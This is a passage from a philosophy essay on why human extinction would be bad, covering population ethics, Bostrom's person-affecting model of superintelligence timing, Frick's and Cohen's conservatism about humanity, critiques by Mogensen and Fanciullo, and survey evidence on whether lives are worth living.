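Under neutrality, Ann's loss of 2 points does not make extinction worse than survival. The third world is better than survival, because the same two people exist in both, the total is higher (16 compared with 15) and they share it more equally. The third world differs from extinction only in that Ben exists, which under neutrality makes it neither better nor worse. If survival were better than extinction, the third world would be too, and that would contradict neutrality.

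The effect gets stronger as the number of future people grows. With 12,500 future people for each person alive now, a tiny improvement in every future life adds up to more than the present generation would lose by dying. Someone who became neutral about future people to focus on present ones may then be unable to say that killing everyone alive now would make the world worse.

One way to resist this is the simple person-affecting view, which compares two worlds by looking only at people who exist in both. Ann is better off if humanity survives, so survival is better than extinction. But the view also implies that the third world is better than survival and yet not better than extinction, and most philosophers think "better than" can't work like that. A contractualist can avoid the problem by not ranking worlds at all, and considering only that Ann can object to a policy that risks extinction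 while Ben can't. This seems to me the most promising reply, though it gives up the ranking of outcomes that governments use whenever they compare costs and benefits. Johann Frick keeps the intuition of neutrality and looks for the reason to prevent extinction in the value of humanity itself.

### Scheffler on what present people lose

The losses to present people discussed so far are years of life, health and peace of mind. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that present people have much more at stake. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death.

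In Scheffler's doomsday case, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. Your own life is no shorter, yet he expects you would find many of your activities less worth doing. A researcher might see little point in working on a cancer treatment that is decades away, and someone who has spent years helping to preserve a language or a religious tradition would know that it would end soon after they died.

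Part of the distress in that case comes from knowing that friends and children will die early. Scheffler's infertility case, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes that source of distress. Everyone becomes infertile, but everyone already alive lives out a full life before humanity dies out. He thinks apathy and despair would still be widespread, even though most of us now carry on quite well knowing that everyone alive today will die. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

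If he is right, the sum for present lives leaves out a large loss to present people. Infertility doesn't shorten their lives, but it could take away much of what they use their lives for. This loss also gives people in the childless world a reason to hesitate, even if they care only about the living. A historian loses her future readers whether or not people chose to stop having children. Still, a generation that chose childlessness might have fewer projects that depend on future people, which could be part of why it made that choice.

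Scheffler's prediction about how people would react is a conjecture and might be wrong. Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, points out that music, friendship and relief from pain would keep much of their value for people with no successors. Susan Wolf doubts that despair would be reasonable. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart, and the audience laughs. If extinction in billions of years is no reason to give up homework, it isn't obvious why extinction in a hundred years should be. Scheffler can answer that projects have a timescale. Cancer research, for example, needs future patients for decades but not for billions of years.

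People can value later generations for their own sake, and Scheffler thinks that we do. If we valued them only for keeping our spirits up, a pill that cured the despair would be as good as a cure for infertility, and so would a convincing lie about babies born on a remote island. Most people would not accept either. Similarly, the cancer researcher wants patients to recover, and believing that they will is no substitute. But the reason to bring later generations into existence does depend on us. It would disappear if people stopped caring about anything that outlasts them, while on the total view it would be unchanged.

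### How this changes the verdict on risky technology

Counting only people alive now gives a reason to reduce most extinction risks. It can also give a reason to accept an extinction risk, if doing so might save people who would otherwise die.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people in assessing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He sets aside his earlier impersonal arguments. Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with humanity. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually.

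His simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he supposes that new medicine would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

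This is true for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, making 60 in all, the limit would be 33%.

This model allows only two options, launching now or never, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose that the risk is 20% today and that safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. During that year, about 2.5% of people die of other causes. They would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about 2 percentage points. These two effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay in Bostrom's model is only eight months. The following table gives some of his other results.

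| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk is 20% today | 50% today | 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

In this model, when the risk is low, cutting it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months, compared with over 10 million years in Bostrom's 2003 essay. Most of the difference comes from leaving out people who don't exist yet.

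The results also depend on how much people value years in the distant future. If they discount each year by 3% relative to the one before, 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full value, and 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk today and safety work that removes 1% of it a year, the best plan changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best plan is again to launch now.

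In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best course in these models is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He also argues that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal delay. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

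The idea predates this paper. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, states that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept an even higher risk.

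In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out existing people's preferences about things other than their own welfare, such as Häggström's own concern for future generations. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take this gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is disturbed that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

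Similar objections came up when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit argued there that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out both. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children favours delay while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He left the wish for the world to continue to a future analysis. He also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better view.

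Scheffler's cases suggest that people strongly want humanity to continue, and leaving that wish out makes a large difference. If everyone alive would mind the end of humanity as much as missing the 1,400 extra years, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to 49%, even when the welfare of future people is given no weight. One critic in the discussion thought that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Another participant doubted that the concern is so strong, since birth rates are falling and governments spend little on the distant future.

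The same critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They were dying too, so on Bostrom's assumptions they should have gambled on any small chance of escaping death, and we might not be here. In practice, gambling would rarely have been justified under the model, because earlier generations never had a technology with a serious chance of success. But if they had, the model would have given our existence no weight, just as it gives none to the people who would be born after us.

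## The argument that humanity is valuable in itself

Some philosophers think humanity is valuable in itself, as a great painting or an ancient forest might be. In their view, this gives us a reason to prevent human extinction regardless of how many people could live in the future or what people alive today would lose. Of the main arguments for reducing existential risk, only this one treats humanity as precious. It appeals especially to people who are neutral about creating happy lives but still think the childless world would lose something. Johann Frick gave the best-known version in 2017, applying to humanity a general idea about valuable things that the political philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism.

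### Cohen's conservatism

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, denied that this conservatism gives anyone a reason to keep unjust institutions.

Suppose a museum owns a fine bronze statue, and a sculptor offers to melt it down and cast a slightly better one from the metal, free of charge. If all that mattered were how much beauty the museum contained, the director should accept. Cohen thinks the director has a reason to refuse. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes Cohen as saying that anyone who happily makes such a swap treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Critics similarly complain that the total view treats people as mere vessels of value.

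Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing, and either could explain the director's reluctance. In *personal valuing*, someone values a thing because of its special relation to her. If the director's mother posed for the old statue, the director has a reason to keep it that other people lack. In *particular valuing*, someone values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the beauty or other value it contains. A visitor seeing the statue for the first time can value it this way. If the museum destroyed it and put a better one in its place, he would still lose something he valued.

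An argument that humanity is valuable in itself needs particular valuing, which would give even an alien visitor a reason to want humanity to last. Personal valuing could explain only why humans want this, since humanity is our own species.

A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Cohen's essay collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists a third strand in his conservatism, that people should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to shape. None of these grounds makes the bias absolute. Cohen could tell the director to accept if the new statue were a masterpiece and the old one merely pleasant. He didn't say how much better a replacement must be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect an account of how much weight his conservative truth should carry against others.

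One reply to Cohen is that he has turned a harmless bias into a principle. Few people would trade their friends for others they would like slightly better. But this may only show how affection works, and it doesn't follow that a stranger has any reason to prefer the existing friendships to the better ones.

Nebel raises a different objection. He takes Cohen to hold that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake, and he gives three kinds of case in which this seems false. Nobody has a reason to make a sandcastle last forever, even if a chemical spray could do it without spoiling its appearance, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could replace it. In the third case, scholars own a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, a fine work in its own right, and could obtain the lost original by destroying the forgery. Cohen's principle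 favors keeping the forgery because it is the one that exists, but Nebel thinks a true conservative would choose the original.

Nebel would keep conservatism but limit it to valuable things for which events can be good or bad, and he would base it on concern for their good. His version clearly covers people, but it covers humanity only if something can be good or bad for humanity itself as well as for its members. Nebel also discusses Samuel Scheffler's version, on which people have reason to preserve only the valuable things they actually value. A generation that had stopped caring whether humanity continued would have a conservative reason to continue it on Cohen's version but not on Scheffler's.

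### Frick's argument

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a moral reason to keep humanity going that doesn't come from adding happy lives to the world. His argument has three steps:

1. Humanity has final value, because of its intellectual, emotional and moral capacities.
2. Anyone who responds fittingly to the value of something that can last will care, among other things, about its continued existence.
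3. So we have a reason to ensure that humanity survives.

The first step relies on humans' capacities to reason, love one another, make art, study the universe and change their behaviour because they see that it is wrong. Frick puts humanity in the same class as natural wonders, great artworks and cultures, which many people value apart from the enjoyment they bring. The argument doesn't depend on these capacities being unique to humans, though they may be. If dolphins had the same capacities, there would be a reason to preserve dolphins as well.

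The second step is a claim about what valuing involves. If someone claimed to value the Great Barrier Reef for its own sake but was indifferent to whether it died next year, we would doubt that she valued it. We wouldn't doubt that she valued a concert just because she didn't mind it ending. In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, Frick limits his claim to things that can survive for a long time if people take care of them, such as persons, species and languages. He credits Christine Korsgaard for the exception for sensations and events, and suggests that the fitting response to those is to savour them rather than cherish them. This deals with most of Nebel's examples of sandcastles and pleasures. Someone like Lenman, who thinks it doesn't matter when the human story ends, might reply that human history is a very long event. But humanity has already lasted for about 300,000 years, and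 individual people can clearly take care of it or neglect it, so it seems more like the reef than the concert.

The conclusion gives no reason to make the population as large as possible. A person who values tigers as a species wants them to survive and thrive, but she needn't want as many tigers as the forests can hold. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, counts this as an advantage of Frick's view, because most people want humanity to continue indefinitely without wanting the Earth to hold as many people as it can support. Frick adds that we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not merely to have it "grimly soldier on" however unhappy its members become.

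The comparison with species has a long history. Grill (2015) traces the attempt to fit humanity's survival into a theory of value to a 1983 article by Thomas Hurka, which opens by noting that Aquinas, Leibniz and Kant all seem to have valued the preservation of animal species. Hurka suggested that an extra person adds a lot of value when there are few people and very little when there are many, so humanity's survival is very important but its growth is not. Unlike Frick, Hurka thinks extra people make the world better.

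How much difference Frick's argument could make depends on how valuable humanity is. In the arithmetic for Parfit's two wars, P stood for the future welfare of people alive today. If V, the value of humanity's survival, replaces the welfare of everyone born later, the gap between the two wars is larger than the gap between peace and the smaller war only if V is more than 0.98P. So to agree with Parfit, Frick would have to hold that humanity's survival matters about as much as all the future welfare of everyone alive today.

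Frick doesn't say whether it does. He takes no stand on how strong the reason is, or on what it is a reason to do, because he thinks we must first find out whether there is one. If V did equal P, a programme that cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would do as much good as saving 16.4 million lives, twice the figure for present people alone. Doubling that figure is a large difference, but the argument from future lives would multiply it by more than 12,000. Frick's argument would come close to that only if humanity became enormously more valuable the longer it lasted.

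The argument also gives stronger grounds for protecting humanity than for protecting any individual human. Suppose again that everyone died painlessly tonight and 8 billion human strangers took their place tomorrow. Humanity would arguably still exist, and its capacities certainly would, so Frick's reason gives little ground for objecting. Cohen's particular valuing can explain what would be wrong, because each person who died was also a particular valuable thing. But then the irreplaceable things are the people, and the argument would apply equally to a disaster that killed 8 billion people and left humanity intact.

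Frick therefore needs the human claim, because the value he describes belongs to humanity itself. He also needs the irreplaceable claim, but only in Cohen's modest form, on which a better successor might be worth the loss of humanity but wouldn't cancel it. He doesn't need the present claim, because he wants humanity to continue into the future and never ranks today's lives above later ones. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what could count as humanity's survival depends on what we value about humans, which may or may not be their biology.

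### Other reasons for humanity to continue

According to several other arguments, too, extinction would mean losing something besides welfare. Most of them use the premise that humans are valuable for what they make possible, which is weaker than Frick's premise.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of technology, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that humans are the only beings known to bear moral responsibility. If they disappeared, so would all known moral responsibility. Jonas concluded that their first duty is to make sure that beings with this capacity go on existing. He thought we owe this to the idea of humanity rather than to particular future people, and he cared more that later generations be able to have duties than that they be happy.

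It isn't obvious that a duty of this kind exists. People have a duty to keep their promises, but no duty to make sure that there are always promises to keep. Jonas needs a reason why responsibility is different, and the most natural one is that responsible beings are valuable in themselves. His argument then becomes much like Frick's, except that it bases humanity's value on one capacity rather than many.

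In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) starts from a reaction some people have to the thought of extinction, that the story can't end here because we aren't done yet. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and the theory of relativity about 100. Each generation builds on what it inherits, and nothing suggests this process is close to its limit. On this view, extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off good cultural developments still to come.

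Knutzen contrasts this with Scheffler's account of why people care about later generations. If the point were only to preserve what people already value, each generation might as well hope that culture never changes. He also separates moral goals, such as fair institutions and an end to hunger, from other goals that make life worth living. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but hunger is a reason to feed people if there are people, and nobody would go hungry if humanity ended. Wanting to know whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason for humanity to continue, so Knutzen thinks the justification for continuing has to come from goals of this second kind.

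He presents the idea as exploratory and as a possible supplement to the argument from future lives. The idea's main weakness is that humanity could one day finish its business, having learned all that it could learn and done whatever else was worth doing. The argument would then give humanity no reason to last another century. It also seems to need some connection between today's culture and the one that completes its projects, since most physicists would still want to work out the answers to our scientific questions for themselves even if aliens had answered them all a billion years ago.

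Many people have made great sacrifices for posterity, for instance by fighting slavery or founding institutions they wouldn't live to use. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that these sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. On their view, a generation that ended humanity would wrong the people who made those sacrifices, even if it did so by having no children.

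Whether the dead have such claims is controversial, and Knutzen is among the sceptics. It is also unclear how long humanity must survive for past sacrifices to have been worthwhile. A man who died fighting slavery in 1863 fought partly for his descendants, and several generations of them have since lived in freedom. It is hard to see why his sacrifice would become pointless if humanity died out in 2200. Finneron-Burns has raised a similar doubt about what it takes for a sacrifice to achieve its benefits. The argument is more convincing for projects that bring benefits only in the distant future, such as the burial of nuclear waste, but those account for a small part of what past people gave up.

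### Achievement and a shorter history

Perfectionists hold that great achievements in art, science, politics or sport are good in themselves, whether or not they make anyone happier. In Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles can choose between a short life with lasting glory and a long, contented life at home. This is a dilemma because he has to weigh glory against welfare, which are different goods. If glory were only a source of welfare, he would just have to work out which life had more welfare.

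At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that perfectionism gives us a strong reason to prevent extinction, because on that view the highest achievements matter most, and these would come in future centuries. The argument relies on a forecast as well as a claim about value, and it isn't obvious that anybody will surpass Bach or Shakespeare. Even if some people do, perfectionism might favour a shorter history, depending on how it combines the value of different achievements.

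Hurka, who developed perfectionism in the most detail, thinks averaging achievement is more plausible than adding it up. Mogensen illustrates this with Francis Ford Coppola, who directed the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* between 1972 and 1979. Coppola's later films include real achievements, but his career would arguably have been more impressive if he had retired in 1980.

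Suppose that 100 generations have averaged 10 on some scale of achievement, and that another 100 would average 8. If we judge human history by its total achievement, the later generations add 800 and humanity should continue. If we judge it by the average achievement per generation, they lower the score from 10 to 9, and it would be better to stop now, even if the later generations were all happy and did worthwhile work.

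Hurka gives a reason to expect such a decline. He thinks that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable, and that the value of repeating it falls towards zero. Unless there are always new things to achieve, a species that lasts long enough will eventually only be able to repeat earlier achievements.

Parfit objected to averaging welfare because it would make the happiness of the ancient Egyptians relevant to whether we should have children today. Averaging achievement has the same problem. If archaeologists discovered that the Egyptians were much better poets than we thought, the average that later generations had to match would rise, which would count in favour of ending humanity. Parfit's own suggestion, that only the highest achievements matter, avoids this problem because a later decline can't lower the peak. But it also implies that after the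 peak nothing more is at stake in terms of achievement.

Another problem affects versions of perfectionism that define excellence by human nature, as Hurka's does. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, humans have evolved into the Eloi, a childlike people with little curiosity or strength. Mogensen points out that the Eloi may be fulfilling their own nature well, so this kind of perfectionism can't easily call the change a loss, a result few perfectionists would want to accept.

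The table below shows which claims each of these arguments depends on. It omits the present claim because none of the arguments gives today's lives more weight than later ones.

| Reason to continue | Positive claim | Human claim | Irreplaceable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's final value | Lives must not be too bad | Yes | Yes, though a better successor might outweigh the loss |
| Moral responsibility | No | Only as bearers of responsibility | Only if no other responsible beings remain |
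| Unfinished projects | Culture must be able to improve | No | Only if nobody else could carry the projects on |
| Debts to the past | Later lives must be worth living | No | Only if nobody else could be the posterity that past people had in mind |
| Achievement | No | Only if human nature defines excellence | Only if nobody else could achieve as much |

### Whether humanity is worth conserving

Mogensen thinks philosophers have overstated the conservative case for humanity. His first objection starts from Cohen's refusal to protect unjust institutions. A feudal estate may have elegant manners and beautiful gardens, but if it depends on serfs, Cohen sees no reason to conserve it, because a thing has to be valuable on the whole and not just in some respect. Humans have the capacities Frick admires, but they are also capable of great evil and of ignoring great evil in others.

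This matters most if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. A conservative might say that humanity should continue anyway, because the total view ignores humanity's own value. Mogensen replies that if humanity's survival would cause so much suffering that extinction would be better on the total view, this would be strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole. Humanity would then fail Cohen's test. Mogensen's objection has less force if lives are good on balance.

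Robert Nozick thought humanity might already have failed. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he wrote that after the Holocaust it "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen takes him to mean that humanity no longer deserves to be preserved for its own sake, as people think the Grand Canyon and the paintings of Fra Angelico do. Nozick didn't mean that killing everyone would be acceptable.

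It is strange to assign guilt to the whole species. The victims of the Holocaust were human too, as were the people who risked their lives to hide them, and it seems perverse that the crime should make the survival of the victims' descendants matter less. A defender of Frick could add that the crime didn't remove the capacities that make humanity valuable. But Nozick's point still has force, because the intelligence and organisation that let people build universities also let them build death camps. If humanity's value rests on its capacities, it would be arbitrary to count them only when people use them well.

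Mogensen also objects that if species and ecosystems are valuable in themselves, a conservative has to care about the ones that humans destroy. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could reach a similar scale in as little as 300 years. Writers who worry about artificial intelligence sometimes say that highly intelligent machines could leave humans in the position other animals are in now. Mogensen observes that this comparison makes humans the existential threat to other animals.

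An optimist could point out that new species tend to follow mass extinctions. Today's tropical rainforests, for example, arose after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. But this can't much comfort a conservative, who denies that new and better things make up for the loss of old ones. Frick can't easily ignore the issue either, because his case draws on the comparison between humanity and other species, and he refers readers in his notes to Holmes Rolston's defence of the view that species have intrinsic value.

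The objection doesn't show that humanity should end, because people can stop destroying species without dying out. A conservative can accept it and still say that humanity, with its unusual capacities, is worth more than most of the species it threatens. But the conservative can't count the loss of humanity and leave out the other losses. If humans went on destroying ecosystems for another thousand years, conservatism might well favour a world without them.

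Mogensen's remaining objection applies to people who, like Frick, combine conservatism with neutrality about creating happy lives. Humanity can survive for long only if new people are born. If adding people can cancel out other goods, as it cancelled out Ann's loss in Broome's example, it can also cancel out the value of humanity's survival. A world in which humanity survives would then be neither better nor worse than one in which it doesn't. Frick can reply that he was looking for a reason to sustain humanity, and that such a reason can exist even if neither outcome is better overall. But like the contractualist's reply to Broome, this gives up the ranking of outcomes.

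### Weighing humanity against the lives in it

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against all *additional value views*, which hold that the reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the welfare of future lives and partly from something else, such as humanity's final value or the sacrifices of past people. He finds the idea attractive at first sight but argues that its defenders can't say how great the extra value is.

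He begins by comparing two outcomes. In one, humanity continues indefinitely, but every future life is miserable and nothing can improve it. In the other, humanity dies out around 2200 because no more people are born, and nobody dies early. Extinction is clearly better, and almost everyone would agree. The additional value therefore can't be large enough to outweigh every amount of misery.

Fanciullo then imagines a less bad future, in which every life would be just barely not worth living. He expects that defenders of additional value would still prefer extinction to this future, but would prefer survival if every life would be just barely worth living. Between these two futures lies a series of others, each differing from the next in one life that is slightly good instead of slightly bad. Fanciullo asks where in the series survival stops being better than extinction.

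His case involves an indefinitely large number of lives, but a smaller version makes the problem easier to see. Suppose there are 1,000 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and extinction has a value of 0. The table compares survival with extinction if only welfare counts, and if humanity's existence adds a value of 100 or 600.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Only welfare counts | Humanity adds 100 | Humanity adds 600 |
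|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | Better | Better | Better |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | Equal | Better | Better |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | Worse | Better | Better |
| 400 | 600 | −200 | Worse | Worse | Better |
| 100 | 900 | −800 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Fanciullo's central case is the third row, where total welfare is barely negative. Defenders of additional value have to decide whether survival is better than extinction in that case.

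If they say no, they can appeal to their own statements that future lives must be flourishing or worth living. But Fanciullo thinks this makes the additional value trivial. It would make the difference in favour of survival only when total welfare was exactly zero, and changing one life from slightly good to slightly bad would outweigh it. That seems very little for something philosophers describe as humanity's final value.

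If they say yes, the switch has to come further down the table, at 550 bad lives if humanity adds 100 and at 800 if it adds 600. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one figure over another.

A defender might deny that there is a precise answer. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either. If they had been, one more paper by Einstein would have put him ahead. Perhaps survival and extinction are *imprecisely equal* in the same way when total welfare is slightly negative. Fanciullo admits that this is coherent and even finds it hard to judge such cases himself. But the defender still thinks that extinction is better when all the lives are bad, so at some point the two outcomes must stop being imprecisely equal. Fanciullo thinks that any choice of that point would again be arbitrary.

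The charge of arbitrariness is weaker than it seems, because any view with more than one value faces a similar question. A city council that cares about both the cathedral and the hospital can't say exactly how many pounds of medical care the cathedral roof is worth, but it can know that the roof is worth something and that it isn't worth closing the hospital. The welfare view has the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide how much joy makes up for how much pain. It gives neat answers here because the example already labels each life as slightly good or slightly bad. Fanciullo concedes that additional value views might be true and that the right weight might just be hard to discover, but he thinks this should make us suspicious of them, particularly when a simpler view is available.

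The simpler welfare view also has problems. Owen Clifton points out in a 2025 paper, summarised by Queen's University, that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 each, have a total welfare of 1 trillion. Ten trillion people in a drab police state, with lives worth 1 each, have ten times as much. Many people would think it much worse to lose the first future to extinction than the second, but the welfare view implies the opposite. Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity, which would be another kind of value in addition to welfare, could explain the usual judgement.

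Fanciullo himself gives the most useful reply to his argument in *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025). He distinguishes *outright* value views, on which humanity's existence adds value regardless, from *conditional* ones, on which it adds value only if some condition is met, such as future lives being good enough. In the earlier paper, he had mentioned conditional views and thought they faced serious trouble. He now argues that the recent objections are a problem for outright views and that many conditional views can avoid them, although each version has drawbacks and all still face a challenge.

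A marriage can have conditional value, in that it is valuable for its own sake but loses that value once both partners are miserable. Frick's view of humanity's value could be either outright or conditional, since he writes that if our descendants' lives were not worth living, the reason to keep humanity going would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". Bad lives would outweigh that reason if humanity's value is outright, but cancel it if the value is conditional.

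The small example shows that a conditional value can still matter. Suppose humanity's existence adds 600, but only if total welfare isn't negative. A future with 550 good lives and 450 bad ones has a total welfare of 100, so it is better than extinction even without this added value. But with it, survival is worth 700 instead of 100, and preventing extinction deserves seven times as much effort. Fanciullo's earlier objection considered only whether the added value changes which outcome is better, but someone dividing money between extinction risks and malaria also needs to know how much better survival is.

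This version makes a single life matter too much. With 500 good lives and 500 bad ones, the future is worth 600, but if one good life becomes slightly bad, the future's value drops to −2. Letting humanity's value rise gradually as lives get better removes this drop. It also makes the additional value small whenever the future is only just worth having, which seems right.

Either version needs an explanation of why humanity's value depends on welfare. Frick bases that value on human capacities, and people whose lives are slightly bad can still reason, love and do science. He could say that the value lies in using these capacities well, in lives that are going well, which fits his remark about flourishing. This would make his claim about humanity more modest than it first appeared, because humanity would be precious only when its members were doing well enough.

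It is reasonable on these terms to believe that humanity is valuable in itself, but that belief doesn't settle whether humanity should survive. Even the outright version with an additional value of 100 favours survival only if fewer than 550 of the 1,000 lives are bad. Someone who thinks, as Benatar does, that every life is bad for the person living it could accept Frick's argument and still prefer the childless world.

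## Whether human life is good on balance

The argument from future lives works only if those lives would be good on balance, and Frick's argument requires that they not be too bad. Nozick doubted that humanity still deserves to survive, but whether lives are good on balance depends on how well they go for the people living them. Surveys provide a good deal of evidence about this, but judging whether extinction would be bad also requires assumptions about value, animals and the future.

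### How people rate their lives

The Gallup World Poll asks people to imagine a ladder on which rung 10 is the best possible life for them and rung 0 is the worst, and then to say which rung they are on now. More than 100,000 people in over 140 countries take part in a typical year, according to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026).

In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) ranked 147 countries by their average answers from 2023 to 2025. Finland came first with 7.8 and Afghanistan came last with 1.4. The United States scored 6.8, China 6.1 and India 4.5. The global median for 2024 was 5.9, according to Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*.

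Gallup classes people as "suffering" if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or below. In the median country, 7% of adults were in this group in 2024, down from 12% in 2014. The worldwide figure in Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* is higher, at 12%, which may be because a median across countries gives Iceland as much weight as India.

People also report positive emotions more than twice as often as negative ones, according to Helliwell and colleagues, who count laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting as positive, and worry, sadness and anger as negative. But negative emotions are becoming more common in every region, and in 2025 Gallup found them well above their level two decades earlier. Frequency is also a crude measure, because an afternoon of grief can outweigh a week of small amusements.

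Some studies come closer to weighing good moments against bad ones. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill describes research in which Matthew Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked people during the day whether they would skip what they were doing if they could. A yes suggests that the person finds the moment worse than no experience. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their day. When the researchers accounted for how good or bad each period was, the bad periods offset only 58% of the value of the good ones.

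These answers are an imperfect guide. Someone might skip a pleasant bus ride because she is impatient to see her friends, or keep a tedious hour of work because she wants to have done it herself. MacAskill also draws on surveys in the United States and India that asked people more directly, for instance whether their lives contain more happiness than suffering. He thinks most people have lives worth living, but a sizeable minority, perhaps one in ten, do not.

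### Where the zero level lies

A ladder score can't show whether a life is worth living, because no rung is defined as the zero level, below which life is not worth living. If it were rung 5, the average life would fall below it in 46 of the 147 countries, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria. If it were rung 2, this would be true only of Afghanistan.

The bottom rung of the ladder is the worst possible life, which could include decades of torture. If that life is much further below zero than the best possible life is above it, and the rungs are evenly spaced, then zero lies well above 5, the middle of the ladder. But people probably don't have decades of torture in mind when they answer, and few of those who choose 4 are likely to mean that they would rather never have lived. Helliwell and colleagues prefer to think about "how full life is rather than how empty", which is sensible for a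 government trying to improve lives but doesn't help to locate zero.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that people can end their lives if they find them not worth living, yet suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. This is weak evidence that most lives are worth living, since the fear of death, religion and concern for relatives would stop many people from killing themselves however unhappy they were. They also accept that the agony of the worst-off people might be intense enough to outweigh the milder happiness of the majority, but conclude that total human welfare today is positive on most views that judge the world by its welfare.

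That conclusion fits the surveys better than its opposite, but how far the good in life outweighs the bad is much less certain than whether it does. This matters because, on some theories of value, adding a life improves the world only if that life is well above neutral.

### When a good life makes the world worse

Critical-level views set a higher standard than the total view. On these views, a life with lifetime welfare w adds w − c to the value of the world, where c is the critical level. When c is 0, this is the total view.

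| Lifetime welfare | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +8 | +6 | +3 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −7 |

A person with a welfare of 3 has a life worth living in every column. But a future with 100 trillion lives at that level has a value of +300 trillion when c = 0 and −200 trillion when c = 5. So two people who agree about how happy everyone will be could still disagree about whether extinction would be a loss.

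The main reason for choosing a positive critical level is to avoid what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. On the total view, any population of very happy people is worse than some much larger population in which everyone's life is barely worth living. A critical level blocks this because barely good lives subtract value. It can also make one long life better than two short ones. On the total view, one life worth 10 is as good as two shorter lives worth 5 each, but with a critical level of 3, the single life adds 7 and the pair adds only 4.

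Critical levels also have an unpleasant consequence. With c = 5, adding ten people at welfare level 3 lowers the value of the world by 20, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by 15. On this view, it is therefore better to create one person in misery than ten people who would be glad to be alive.

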